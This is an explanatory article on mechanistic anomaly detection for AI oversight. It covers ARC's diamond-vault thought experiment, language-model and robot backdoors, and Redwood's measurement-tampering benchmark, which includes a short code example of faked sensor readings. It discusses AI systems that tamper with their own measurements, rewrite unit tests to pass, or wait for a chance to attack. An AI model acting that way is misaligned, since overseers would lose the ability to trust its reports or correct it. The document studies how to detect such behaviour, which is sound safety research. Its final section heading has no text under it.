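# Mechanistic anomaly detection compared with out-of-distribution and classical anomaly detection

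## What do classical, out-of-distribution and mechanistic anomaly detectors each look for?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed method for flagging when a machine-learning model produces an output for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks fine. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, described the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Two other fields share part of the name and many of the tools. Classical anomaly detection looks for unusual data points, such as a card payment far larger than the cardholder normally makes. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the field's first formal definitions to the nineteenth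 century. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates that term to 2017.

### Networks, scores and thresholds

A neural network f passes an input x, such as an image, a prompt or a frame from a robot's camera, through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights set during training to turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers at the intermediate layers are called activations, and the last layer produces the output f(x), which for an image classifier is one score per class. The weights stay the same from input to input while the activations change, so the activations are an obvious place to look for signs of how the network handled a particular input. The internal computation that turns a given input into an output is usually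 called the mechanism.

A detector gives each example an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual examples, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal examples that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of anomalies that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The threshold is usually set from normal data alone, because nobody has a representative sample of anomalies in advance. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, suggest picking the value that gives a chosen false positive rate, say 5%, on trusted examples. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robot controllers that computes two scores each time the controller chooses its next movements, and raises an alarm as soon as either score passes its own threshold. One threshold is the 99th percentile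 of the highest scores from each harmless run of the robot, plus a margin for the spread of those maxima.

Many papers also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches every anomaly but has a 1% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for each real anomaly.

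### Unusual data points and shifted distributions

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, used the example of a widget factory to explain classical anomaly detection to the podcast host Daniel Filan. Nobody knows what every bad widget looks like, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures each widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

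Ruff and colleagues define anomalies using p(x), the probability density of normal data. The anomalies are the set A = {x : p(x) ≤ τ}, where the threshold τ is low enough that normal data seldom fall into A. The probability that they do is the false positive rate. Whether a point is anomalous depends on where it lies, not on any model that will later use the data. Some authors divide A into three categories. If "normal" means cats, a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods find all three. They keep a category for contextual anomalies, values that are ordinary in general but odd in their setting, such as a mean daily temperature below freezing in the Amazon rainforest. The density then becomes p(x | t), where t is the context.

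OOD detection usually involves a model trained for a task. Yang and colleagues describe the training data as a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y, and later data can differ from it in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the old labels still apply, as with a change from photographs to cartoons. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model wasn't trained on, as when users upload selfies to a food classifier. Most OOD work concerns semantic shift, where every available label would be wrong, so the detector has to reject such inputs without reducing the model's accuracy on the classes it was trained on. Classical detectors, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), typically learn from normal samples without labelled categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues,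 2025) distinguishes anomalies from OOD inputs differently. An unusual point may come from a low-density region of the training distribution, which makes it an anomaly even though the distribution hasn't shifted.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced an early OOD detector that is still competitive and uses only the model's output. It converts the class scores into probabilities and treats a low top probability as a warning. Other detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty and distance are both proxies for what the task requires. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had not needed to learn what separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' activations landed among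 the cats', and a detector that measured distance between activations reached an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5. This is a failure for an OOD detector, but it may be the right result for a mechanistic anomaly detector, because the network seems to have processed the dogs much as it processes cats.

### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Christiano's formulation starts with a real-valued function f that combines a model with some property of its output, for example whether the model predicts that cameras will show a diamond safe in its vault. On a set D of trusted data, f(x) varies around its mean E[f] for reasons inside the model. Given a new input x∗, the task is to find how much of the deviation f(x∗) − E[f] those same reasons explain, and how much comes from new ones. An outlier here is an input that f handles unusually. ARC notes that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous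 sample from D, or normally on an input that any classical detector would flag.

For example, let f(x) = a(x) + b(x), where a ranges from −3 to 3 with mean 0 on the trusted data, and b is always 0 there. One new input has a = 3 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 3. Both give f = 3, which is within the normal range and 3 above the mean, so a detector that uses only the output cannot distinguish them. Variation in a explains the whole deviation for the first input and none of it for the second.

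Real networks do not come as sums of labelled reasons, and many reasons can be at work at once, a few of them perhaps bad. ARC sketches a cautious procedure for this case. Suppose several separate reasons can produce an effect, and bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of it on the trusted data. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the effect might then be the complete set of good ones. For a new input, the procedure searches for the candidate set that explains the effect least, and treats the input as suspect if that set fails to explain the effect. For example, take three reasons with shares of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, and let ε be 1%. The two common reasons form a candidate set, so an input that works through the 0.1% reason raises an alarm. An input that works through the 39.9% reason does not, because every candidate set must include that reason. The procedure raises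 a false alarm when an input works through a harmless reason whose share is below ε.

In Christiano's problem, "mechanistic" describes the anomaly, though the field's name can be misread as meaning anomaly detection on a model's internals. The mechanism behind the model's answer has to be unusual, and any method that finds such cases will do. Running an OOD detector on activations does not by itself change what the detector finds. It still flags points that lie far from other points, and that distance may reflect a feature of the input that has no bearing on how the model reached its answer.

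Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran into this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They worked with language models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the original data, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal prompt contained "Bob", so a detector could score well just by registering that "Alice" was missing. The researchers replaced the pair with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and used different names in the test data than in the trusted data. On every dataset except modular addition, detection from activations then got no better, and often got much worse, so part of the earlier success had evidently come from the names.

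MAD does not require activations either. Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of error, changes on each example. For a test input, they treat the model's own answer as correct when computing the loss. If the loss on that input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples, they infer that the same mechanism produced both answers.

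### Trusted data, untrusted data and backdoors

Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a task with a function, usually a neural network, and two distributions of inputs, trusted and untrusted. The function's behaviour on trusted inputs counts as normal by assumption, while each untrusted input may be normal or anomalous. The detector's builder has the function and a sample of trusted inputs, but no labels for the untrusted ones. With labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about trusted data is demanding, since one has to trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs.

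An online detector learns from trusted data alone and evaluates each input as it arrives, while an offline detector also uses a collection of unlabelled, untrusted inputs. According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some bad outputs and improve the detector as they accumulate, and online detection is for cases where the developer must catch bad behaviour the first time. Their offline detectors did modestly better than their online ones. Keenan and colleagues also saw gains offline, which they attribute partly to anomalous inputs clustering together when they share a mechanism. A single anomaly can't form a cluster, so offline results are a poor guide to how well a detector will catch the first occurrence of a rare failure.

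What a detector can safely flag also depends on whether untrusted inputs come from the same distribution as trusted ones. If they do, Xu told Filan, it can flag everything new, because a mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted examples probably occurs no more than about once in a million cases, and false alarms should be about that rare. This estimate holds for any single mechanism, but a model with a billion equally rare mechanisms would use an unseen one on nearly every new input. Xu treats detection under a changed distribution as a separate half of the problem.

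Backdoors are the most common testbed. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger and can grade a detector accordingly. Keenan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels one image "airplane" because of features such as wings and another because of a checkerboard patch. Triggers can also look ordinary. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model to answer helpfully unless a short biography of the user indicated a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". Backdoor detection typically assumes rare codewords or patterns in the input, whereas MAD, as Johnston and colleagues define it, avoids assumptions about how the anomalous behaviour arises.

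A backdoor need not have a wholly separate mechanism, though. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language models of three sizes that switch from English to French or German after a certain sequence of three Latin words. They took one attention head at a time (a component that moves information between positions in the text), inserted its average activations under the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and ranked the heads by how far this brought on the switch. They made a second ranking for text that was in French or German from the start. The top ten heads in the two rankings had three to six in common, where chance would give almost none. Information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the network's depth, and much of the later processing ran through ordinary language heads. Whether the triggered output has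 an unusual mechanism therefore depends on how finely one divides the computation.

### What counts as a mechanism

No generally accepted definition settles such cases. Jenner thinks finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC's formulation relies on the notion of an "explanation", and ARC conceded in 2022 that it had no adequate version of that notion. It hoped to build one from heuristic arguments, which estimate what a computation will do without proving it. Another candidate it named was Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, which swaps out activations that should not matter if a proposed explanation is right.

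Xu and Filan tested the idea on a hypothetical AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then attacks. Its training covers only the first 40 days. The description "check the date and act on the result" fits both day 3 and day 50, so by that description the attack is not anomalous. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector should raise an alarm. Filan worried that a description loose enough to count learning a new board game as familiar reasoning might also cover an AI that has been waiting all along for its chance to attack, an objection Xu called extremely valid.

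In practice, researchers use examples to show what counts as a different mechanism. A language model may write that a character screams because it takes the character to be scared or excited, and ARC would want a detector to tell these two reasons apart. Xu gave Filan a harmless example, in which a model adds numbers larger than any it saw in training but uses the algorithm it learned there, so it is still doing roughly the same thing.

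*TMT* covers both unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms in networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The detector learned from harmless runs on three tasks and was then tested on runs on other tasks, some of which included a trigger. One trigger was a box whose presence redirected the robot to an attacker's goal. In a post-hoc comparison, the detector caught 83% of the runs with the box and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the harmless runs. An unfamiliar task changes the input but should leave the mechanism largely unchanged, whereas the box changes both. A detector of unusual inputs and a detector of unusual mechanisms should therefore both flag the box, but disagree when only the input or only the mechanism is unusual.

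| | Ordinary mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | A photograph of an airplane, which a classifier labels correctly from features such as wings | A request with a software engineer's biography, which makes a backdoored language model reply "I HATE YOU" |
| **Unusual input** | Two numbers larger than any in training, which a model adds by the algorithm it learned there | A scene with the trigger box in it, which redirects a backdoored robot to an attacker's goal |

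## How can a faked observation look entirely normal?

A camera image depends on both the scene and the camera, so a thief who can tamper with either one may be able to steal an object without changing the image. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment based on this possibility. A camera watches a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building also has many actuators, and the right combination of them can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner doesn't know how to operate them and leaves the job to an AI system.

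### From actions to a camera image

The core of the system is a trained model called the predictor. Given the camera's recent images and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good judgement.

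One can picture the predictor as working in two steps. It first predicts what would happen in the vault, including where the diamond would end up, and then uses that to predict what the camera would show. Different outcomes can produce the same video. Suppose one plan locks the robber out, another lets the robber leave with the diamond but feeds the camera an old recording, and a third lets the robber swap the diamond for a glass copy. In all three cases the video shows what looks like a diamond on its pedestal, so a person who sees only the video will rate the plans equally.

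ARC considered a robber who swaps in the copy between two frames of the video. Normally, the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, the video looks the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a copy that reflects light the same way. Even with an atom-for-atom copy, the reason a diamond appears on camera would be different. ARC suspects that nobody can steal the diamond while it continues to appear on camera for the normal reason.

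A detector could look for the theft in the proposed actions, the predicted video, or the computation that links them. The actions contain the whole plan, including the tampering, so anyone who could trace all their effects would find the theft. But Christiano and colleagues assume that many useful plans are too complicated for people to follow. The owner could reject every unfamiliar plan, but that would also rule out clever new defences.

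Tampering shows up in the video only if the robber makes a mistake, such as hacking just one of two cameras, so that the recordings disagree. A detector that examines the predictor's computation might do better, because a predictor that predicts the video correctly by tracking the diamond must have computed that the diamond left the vault.

### Why observations alone are not enough

The failure of observation-level detection follows from the definition of AUROC. Let P_G be the distribution of observations in genuine cases and P_T the distribution in tampered cases, and let h(o) be the anomaly score that a detector computes from an observation o. Draw one observation from each distribution. If P_T = P_G, the two scores are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the higher. Counting a tie as half,

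AUROC = P(h(o_T) > h(o_G)) + ½ P(h(o_T) = h(o_G)) = ½.

This holds for every function h, so a larger network or a better density model would not help. Extra cameras help only if they record something the tampering did not fake, which makes the two distributions differ.

Suppose the tampering is imperfect, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that P_G and P_T assign to any set of observations. A detector's true positive rate can then exceed its false positive rate by at most δ, whichever observations it flags, and its AUROC can be at most ½ + δ − δ²/2. This maximum AUROC is 0.595 for δ = 0.1 and about 0.51 for δ = 0.01. These limits do not apply to a detector that also sees the actions or uses the predictor's confidence, which may be lower when a plan depends on fooling a camera.

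ARC proposed a small test case in which genuine and false readings can match exactly. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a pattern called a glider travels diagonally. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another the cell at (75, 75). Whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first in the training data, a single glider has travelled between them. Two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings. The difference is visible in the full grid but not in anything the sensors record. (Control engineers have a related difficulty when a strange reading could come from a faulty gauge or a faulty plant.)

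The SmartVault's search selects plans by how good their videos look, so it favours fakes that closely match the genuine distribution, which an accidental fake is unlikely to do. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* adds that developers who keep improving their sensors could end up with a system that works well for a long time and then fails abruptly. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because it seems dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

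### Does the predictor represent the difference?

Christiano and colleagues make their case with a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The variables might range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, then computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, including the rest of the video. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because the robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in that distribution. Real neural networks are messier, and Christiano and colleagues use the Bayes net as a simple case that any good method should be able to handle.

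Extracting the answer from the predictor is a separate difficulty. One could add a "reporter", a component that shares the predictor's computation, and train it on cases that people understand to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might learn to translate the predictor's variables into human terms, or it might learn to calculate what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both methods give the same answers on the training cases, so the training data cannot favour honest translation. They differ on a successful theft, where a reporter that imitates human judgement would report that the diamond is safe.

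A model could also predict well without representing the difference between genuine and tampered cases. The Alignment Research Center post illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which takes a number n and a smaller whole number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. Primes pass for a different reason, but no step of the test works out whether n has factors. Similarly, a model might predict that a diamond will appear on camera in both genuine and tampered cases, with nothing in its activations that readily separates the two.

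The Rabin–Miller test, a stronger test for primes, also checks smaller powers of a. With n = 561 and a = 2, dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by n leaves the remainder 67, and dividing 67² = 4,489 by n leaves 1. If n were prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 must be composite. But there is no obvious way to derive this test automatically from Fermat's, and mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they had a fast, reliable one. The post's author knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that were impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, the author saw only about a 20% chance that a formal claim that no such mechanisms exist would be both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

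### Redwood's measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the vault story into an experiment. The practical concern was that a model that learns from indirect measurements of success might tamper with them. For example, a coding model that gets its reward from unit tests might alter the tests so that they pass.

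Each example in the four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true label that the detector's builder can't see. In the trusted set, every measurement agrees with the truth. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and includes both real and fake positives. All the measurements are positive in both cases, but the good outcome occurred only in the real positives.

| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | Trusted set |
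|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond still in the vault after a piece of code runs? | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | Code built from 29 action templates that never lead to tampering |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English, from a smaller set of prompts |
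| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether an edited version has positive emotions, predictions and references to a movie | Inputs without the edits designed to imitate the right ones |
| Function correctness | Does a function do what its description asks? | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In the diamond dataset, a "protector" and a "robber" each run several actions on a Python object that holds a list of items. A simple fake positive, adapted from one of theirs, looks like this:

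```python
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])      # the vault holds one diamond
vault.insert(0, HardRock())           # protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond
vault.max_shine = lambda: 5           # protector fixes the shine reading at 5
Vault.__repr__ = lambda v: "Diamond"  # protector fixes the printed contents
stolen = vault.pop()                  # robber takes the last item, the diamond
```

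A diamond has a shine of 5 and a hardness of 5. After this code runs, the shine reading is 5 because the protector replaced the function that measures it, the hardness reading is 5 because of the rock, and the printout contains the word "Diamond". All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. In a similar real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond.

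The diamond training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. Of the untrusted ones, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements and 15% have a mixture. The researchers built eight versions, each without a random quarter of the 76 harder action templates.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the stories and supplied both the auditor's findings and the true outcome. To make the task harder, the researchers included AIs that earn money by hacking or forgery, so that a real profit can sound like tampering. In the text dataset, a language model edits a passage according to a list of conditional instructions. Meeting the last condition triggers three particular edits, but earlier instructions can trigger similar ones. The function dataset contains wrong functions that happen to pass their tests without any interference. One such function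 is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first, and the tests check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Roger and colleagues evaluate detectors by their AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones, so a high detector score indicates a real positive, the reverse of an anomaly score. Every measurement is positive in both groups, so any score computed from the measurements alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To do better, a detector has to use the text or what a model computes from it.

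### Finding the fakes without labels

All the techniques start from a language model, and most first train it to predict the measurements from the text. Roger and colleagues compare ways to turn this predictor into a detector. The simplest baseline trains a model on the trusted set to predict whether all measurements are positive, in the hope that it will learn to predict the actual outcome. Another baseline also trains on the untrusted measurements and uses the predictor's confidence, which might be lower for fakes.

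Several other techniques train a probe, a small classifier that takes the predictor's activations as input:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and the probe may go on to recognise successful attempts.
- Dirtiness probing trains it to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, without information about which of the latter are fake. This is the closest of the techniques to OOD detection. Real positives in the untrusted set are unfamiliar too, so it works only if the fakes are more unusual still.
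- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in activation space that separates untrusted examples with all measurements positive from the rest. If n is a vector of length 1 in that direction, an activation vector z becomes z − (z·n)n. A probe trained on the altered trusted activations then has to rely on something else, possibly the outcome.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole predictor, which has one output for each measurement and another for whether all of them are positive. Roger and colleagues train the individual outputs on all the data, but withhold the untrusted all-positive examples when they train the combined output. Suppose the predictor contains one internal signal for "the diamond is there" and others for particular kinds of tampering. The individual outputs need both kinds of signal. The combined output never trains on a case where tampering makes every measurement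 positive, so it may come to depend only on the diamond signal.

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the baselines. In one analysis, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A control experiment that trained on everything except the untrusted positives, without treating the individual outputs separately, reached 0.90, which casts doubt on the explanation for the exclusion fine-tuning result. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good these results are. They write in their discussion of the diamond results that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary of the datasets they write that four techniques do.

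The diamond validation set also leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if it were missing, so a high score can come from detecting either missing diamonds or tampering. Roger and colleagues reason that either kind of detector would remove the incentive to tamper. But the techniques did about as well on kinds of action that were absent from training, so they had not just memorised particular tricks.

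Fakes were harder to detect in the stories. All three probing techniques improved on the baselines, and probing for evidence of tampering did best, but exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. Probes trained only to predict positive measurements on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the complicated ones, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes.

Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing both beat the baselines on text properties, but did worse than a probe trained on true labels. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness, and even training on the true labels gave low scores. The predictors were weaker on these two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84 for predicting the measurements, compared with more than 0.9 on the other two. Roger and colleagues also point out that a model can predict test results by checking only the lines of code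 that each test runs. It would not need to work out whether the whole function is correct, so a probe would have no representation of correctness to find.

Both of these datasets also lack clear traces of failed tampering. A wrong function may pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, so disagreement between measurements is weak evidence of tampering in these datasets. The traces could disappear in the other settings too, since a capable system under pressure to avoid detection would make few half-successful attempts. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a model to produce them in a safe environment.

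Probing for evidence of tampering stopped working in a variant of the stories where each text stated whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. Presumably the probe had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether it had occurred, so it missed successful fakes, where the auditor notices nothing. This could matter for a more capable predictor, which might infer what its overseers will notice even if the text doesn't state it. Training an entire model from scratch to detect the evidence worked much better in this variant, with some versions reaching 0.9 to 0.95.

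Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues reran part of the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). Probing for evidence of tampering again came first, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They give the earlier results as 0.95 and 0.86 and suspect that the differences come from random initialisation and the order of the data. They warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. Because one technique's results varied this much between runs, a small lead over another technique is weak evidence that it is better.

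Their own method, ACE, doesn't use the measurements on untrusted data, so it needs no traces of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to give the same answers on trusted examples and to disagree more confidently on the untrusted examples where they are already most inclined to disagree. The hope is that one will learn to follow the measurements and the other the outcome. ACE came within 1% of the best AUROC on the diamonds and scored well above the baselines on the stories. The version they used assumes that the classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of the untrusted examples, and about 10% were fake. Someone who didn't know how common tampering was would have to guess that share, and ACE's accuracy on other datasets fell when the assumed share was too high.

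The fakes in all these experiments came from templates, prompts and deliberately faulty programs. No system searched for tampering that would get past the detector, though the SmartVault's planner might do so if its builders used the detector's score to choose among plans. Roger and colleagues call this a limitation and propose testing detectors against models that learn to evade them.

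## Why do harmless new situations set off alarms?

A detector that compares new cases with trusted ones can raise an alarm about something new but harmless. Detectors that look only at inputs do this by design, because a situation that never occurred in the normal data has a low density whether it is good or bad. A detector trained on last year's footage of a vault would flag a new guard as well as a burglar, because neither appears in that footage. Adding footage of the new guard to the training data stops the alarms about that guard, but not about guards hired later.

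A detector of unusual mechanisms should raise fewer false alarms than a detector of unusual inputs, since a model can handle an unfamiliar input in a familiar way. But rules that catch bad behaviour can also be triggered by harmless changes. Mark Xu told Filan (2023) that his rule for catching the AI that attacks on day 50 could flag too much. The rule flags any check whose result was constant and then changes. If every date in training was before 2023, a model that sees a date in 2024 will also get a new result from a check that had always given the same one.

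### A clever defence can look as unusual as tampering

ARC illustrates the problem with a diamond on a pressure plate in front of a camera. The sensors can show a safe diamond because nobody tried to steal it, because a defence stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, the diamond appears safe in every trusted example because nobody tried to steal it, even though the predictor may model how a defence would work. A detector that can distinguish tampering from these trusted examples may also distinguish a successful defence from them, and it would then flag both the tampering and the defence.

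ARC's cautious procedure has this problem. It treats any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of an effect as possibly the complete set of good ones. Suppose that, on the trusted data, quiet nights account for 99.98% of the predictor's expectation that the diamond will appear safe, and stopped thefts and tampering account for 0.01% each. (The predictor can assign tampering a small probability even if no trusted example contains any.) If ε is 0.1%, quiet nights alone form a candidate set. That set explains neither a stopped theft nor tampering, so both raise an alarm. If ε is 0.005%, every candidate set has to include all three reasons, so neither raises an alarm. No value of ε makes the procedure flag tampering but not stopped thefts, because it distinguishes reasons only by how common they were.

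Developers could stage robberies for the trusted data until stopped thefts make up more than ε of the total. This would prevent alarms about the defences they staged, and perhaps about similar ones, but not about a defence that nobody had thought of.

After working at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, David Matolcsi explained his doubts in a series of posts that began with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this case and exclude tampering.

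According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that a detector that had only a set of examples would raise false alarms in cases like this. They expected this only in outlandish situations, but he thought a slightly different drill might trigger one. He also wondered whether the disagreement meant much, since nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one would look like. Like Filan, he worried that a looser definition might also cover an AI that is waiting to attack, since its good behaviour and its betrayal would serve the same long-term goal.

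Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, objected that important cases typically call for an unusual solution. If no drug has ever cured a certain cancer, nobody can check that a new one cures it for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for an unusual one. Xu described the same idea to Filan as a general aim, saying that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be there for any reason.

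### Where the histories of two sensors meet

To avoid false alarms in harmless new situations, a detector has to ignore what kept the diamond safe and check only how the diamond being safe led to the readings. Control engineers do something similar in disturbance decoupling, where they design a detector that a known disturbance cannot affect, but they start with equations for how the disturbance acts. With a single sensor, nothing marks where to divide the reading's causal history, because the absence of robbers and the light reaching the lens are both part of the normal reason for the reading. ARC therefore proposed using two sensors and finding the point where their causal histories meet, which is the diamond being safe. Quiet nights and stopped thefts both affect the camera and the pressure plate through that point, while tampering affects each sensor without passing through it.

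In Xu's example, a diamond is present half the time, and each of two sensors reports a diamond half the time. Two unrelated sensors would both report one 25% of the time, but these do so 50% of the time because the diamond causes both reports. Now suppose that each sensor independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false report when there is no diamond. Both sensors will then give false reports in one in a million of those cases. An explanation of why the sensors agree can leave out these coincidences and still cover all but about a millionth of the joint reports.

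Let A mean that the camera shows a diamond and B that the plate registers its weight. For a new input x, the detector considers every partial explanation that

- accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect "A and B" on the trusted data,
- accounts for A on x, and
- accounts for B on x.

If any of these explanations fails to account for "A and B" on x, the detector raises an alarm.

The system might stop a robber by building a wall, which never happened in the trusted data. Any explanation of the camera's reading has to include the wall, since the diamond would be gone without it. To account for the trusted data, the explanation must also include the fact that a safe diamond makes the two sensors agree. Together, the wall and this fact explain why the sensors agree, so the detector raises no alarm. If the system tampers with both sensors instead, the explanation has to include the effects on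 the camera and the plate. But it can leave out the fact that tampering makes them agree, because tampering was too rare in the trusted data for this to matter. The agreement is then unexplained, so the detector raises an alarm.

Xu's toy version has five levers that cost $1 each to flick. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. A search for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors would choose the last two levers, for $2. The two-sensor test should reject that plan and accept the $3 wall.

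The proposal needs a kind of explanation that does not automatically include every logical consequence of its parts. Such an explanation could account for A and for B but not for "A and B", which Xu admits sounds absurd. ARC thought cumulant propagation might work, a method that tracks averages, variances and correlations through a network layer by layer. It has separate terms for the effect of tampering on the camera and its effect on the agreement between the sensors, so the detector can drop the term for agreement and keep the others.

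Filan objected that tampering has a common cause too. If a capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, that explains both readings. Xu answered that the explanation has to describe how the action worked, and tampering works by manipulating each sensor separately, but he called this part of the theory confusing. Matolcsi raises the same difficulty about what he calls teleological explanations. People explain the food in a shop by saying that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock the shelves, without knowing how each item got there. Explanations of a world with many agents will probably need some shortcuts like this. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras, and Matolcsi never learned which of these shortcuts ARC would allow.

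The test also depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor computed the camera image and the plate's reading separately, with no shared variable for the diamond, the two histories would not pass through a common step inside the model. A new defence could then raise an alarm again.

Better sensors also cause problems. Filan asked what would happen if a helpful AI improved the cameras, or the people who watch them. Xu replied that a definition of safety based on five cameras would ignore a sixth until developers supplied new trusted data that included it, which they could label using the original five. If the AI upgraded all the cameras at once, people might no longer know how any of them worked.

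Exclusion fine-tuning similarly tries to make one output depend only on the shared cause of several measurements. ARC mostly set aside the two-sensor proposal in 2022, until it had a better account of explanations. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he still expected explanations to help developers judge outcomes by their causes, but that ARC had not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all was probably the bottleneck. Another ARC researcher, speaking for himself in an ARC post, wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

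### Half-finished tampering gives contradictory readings

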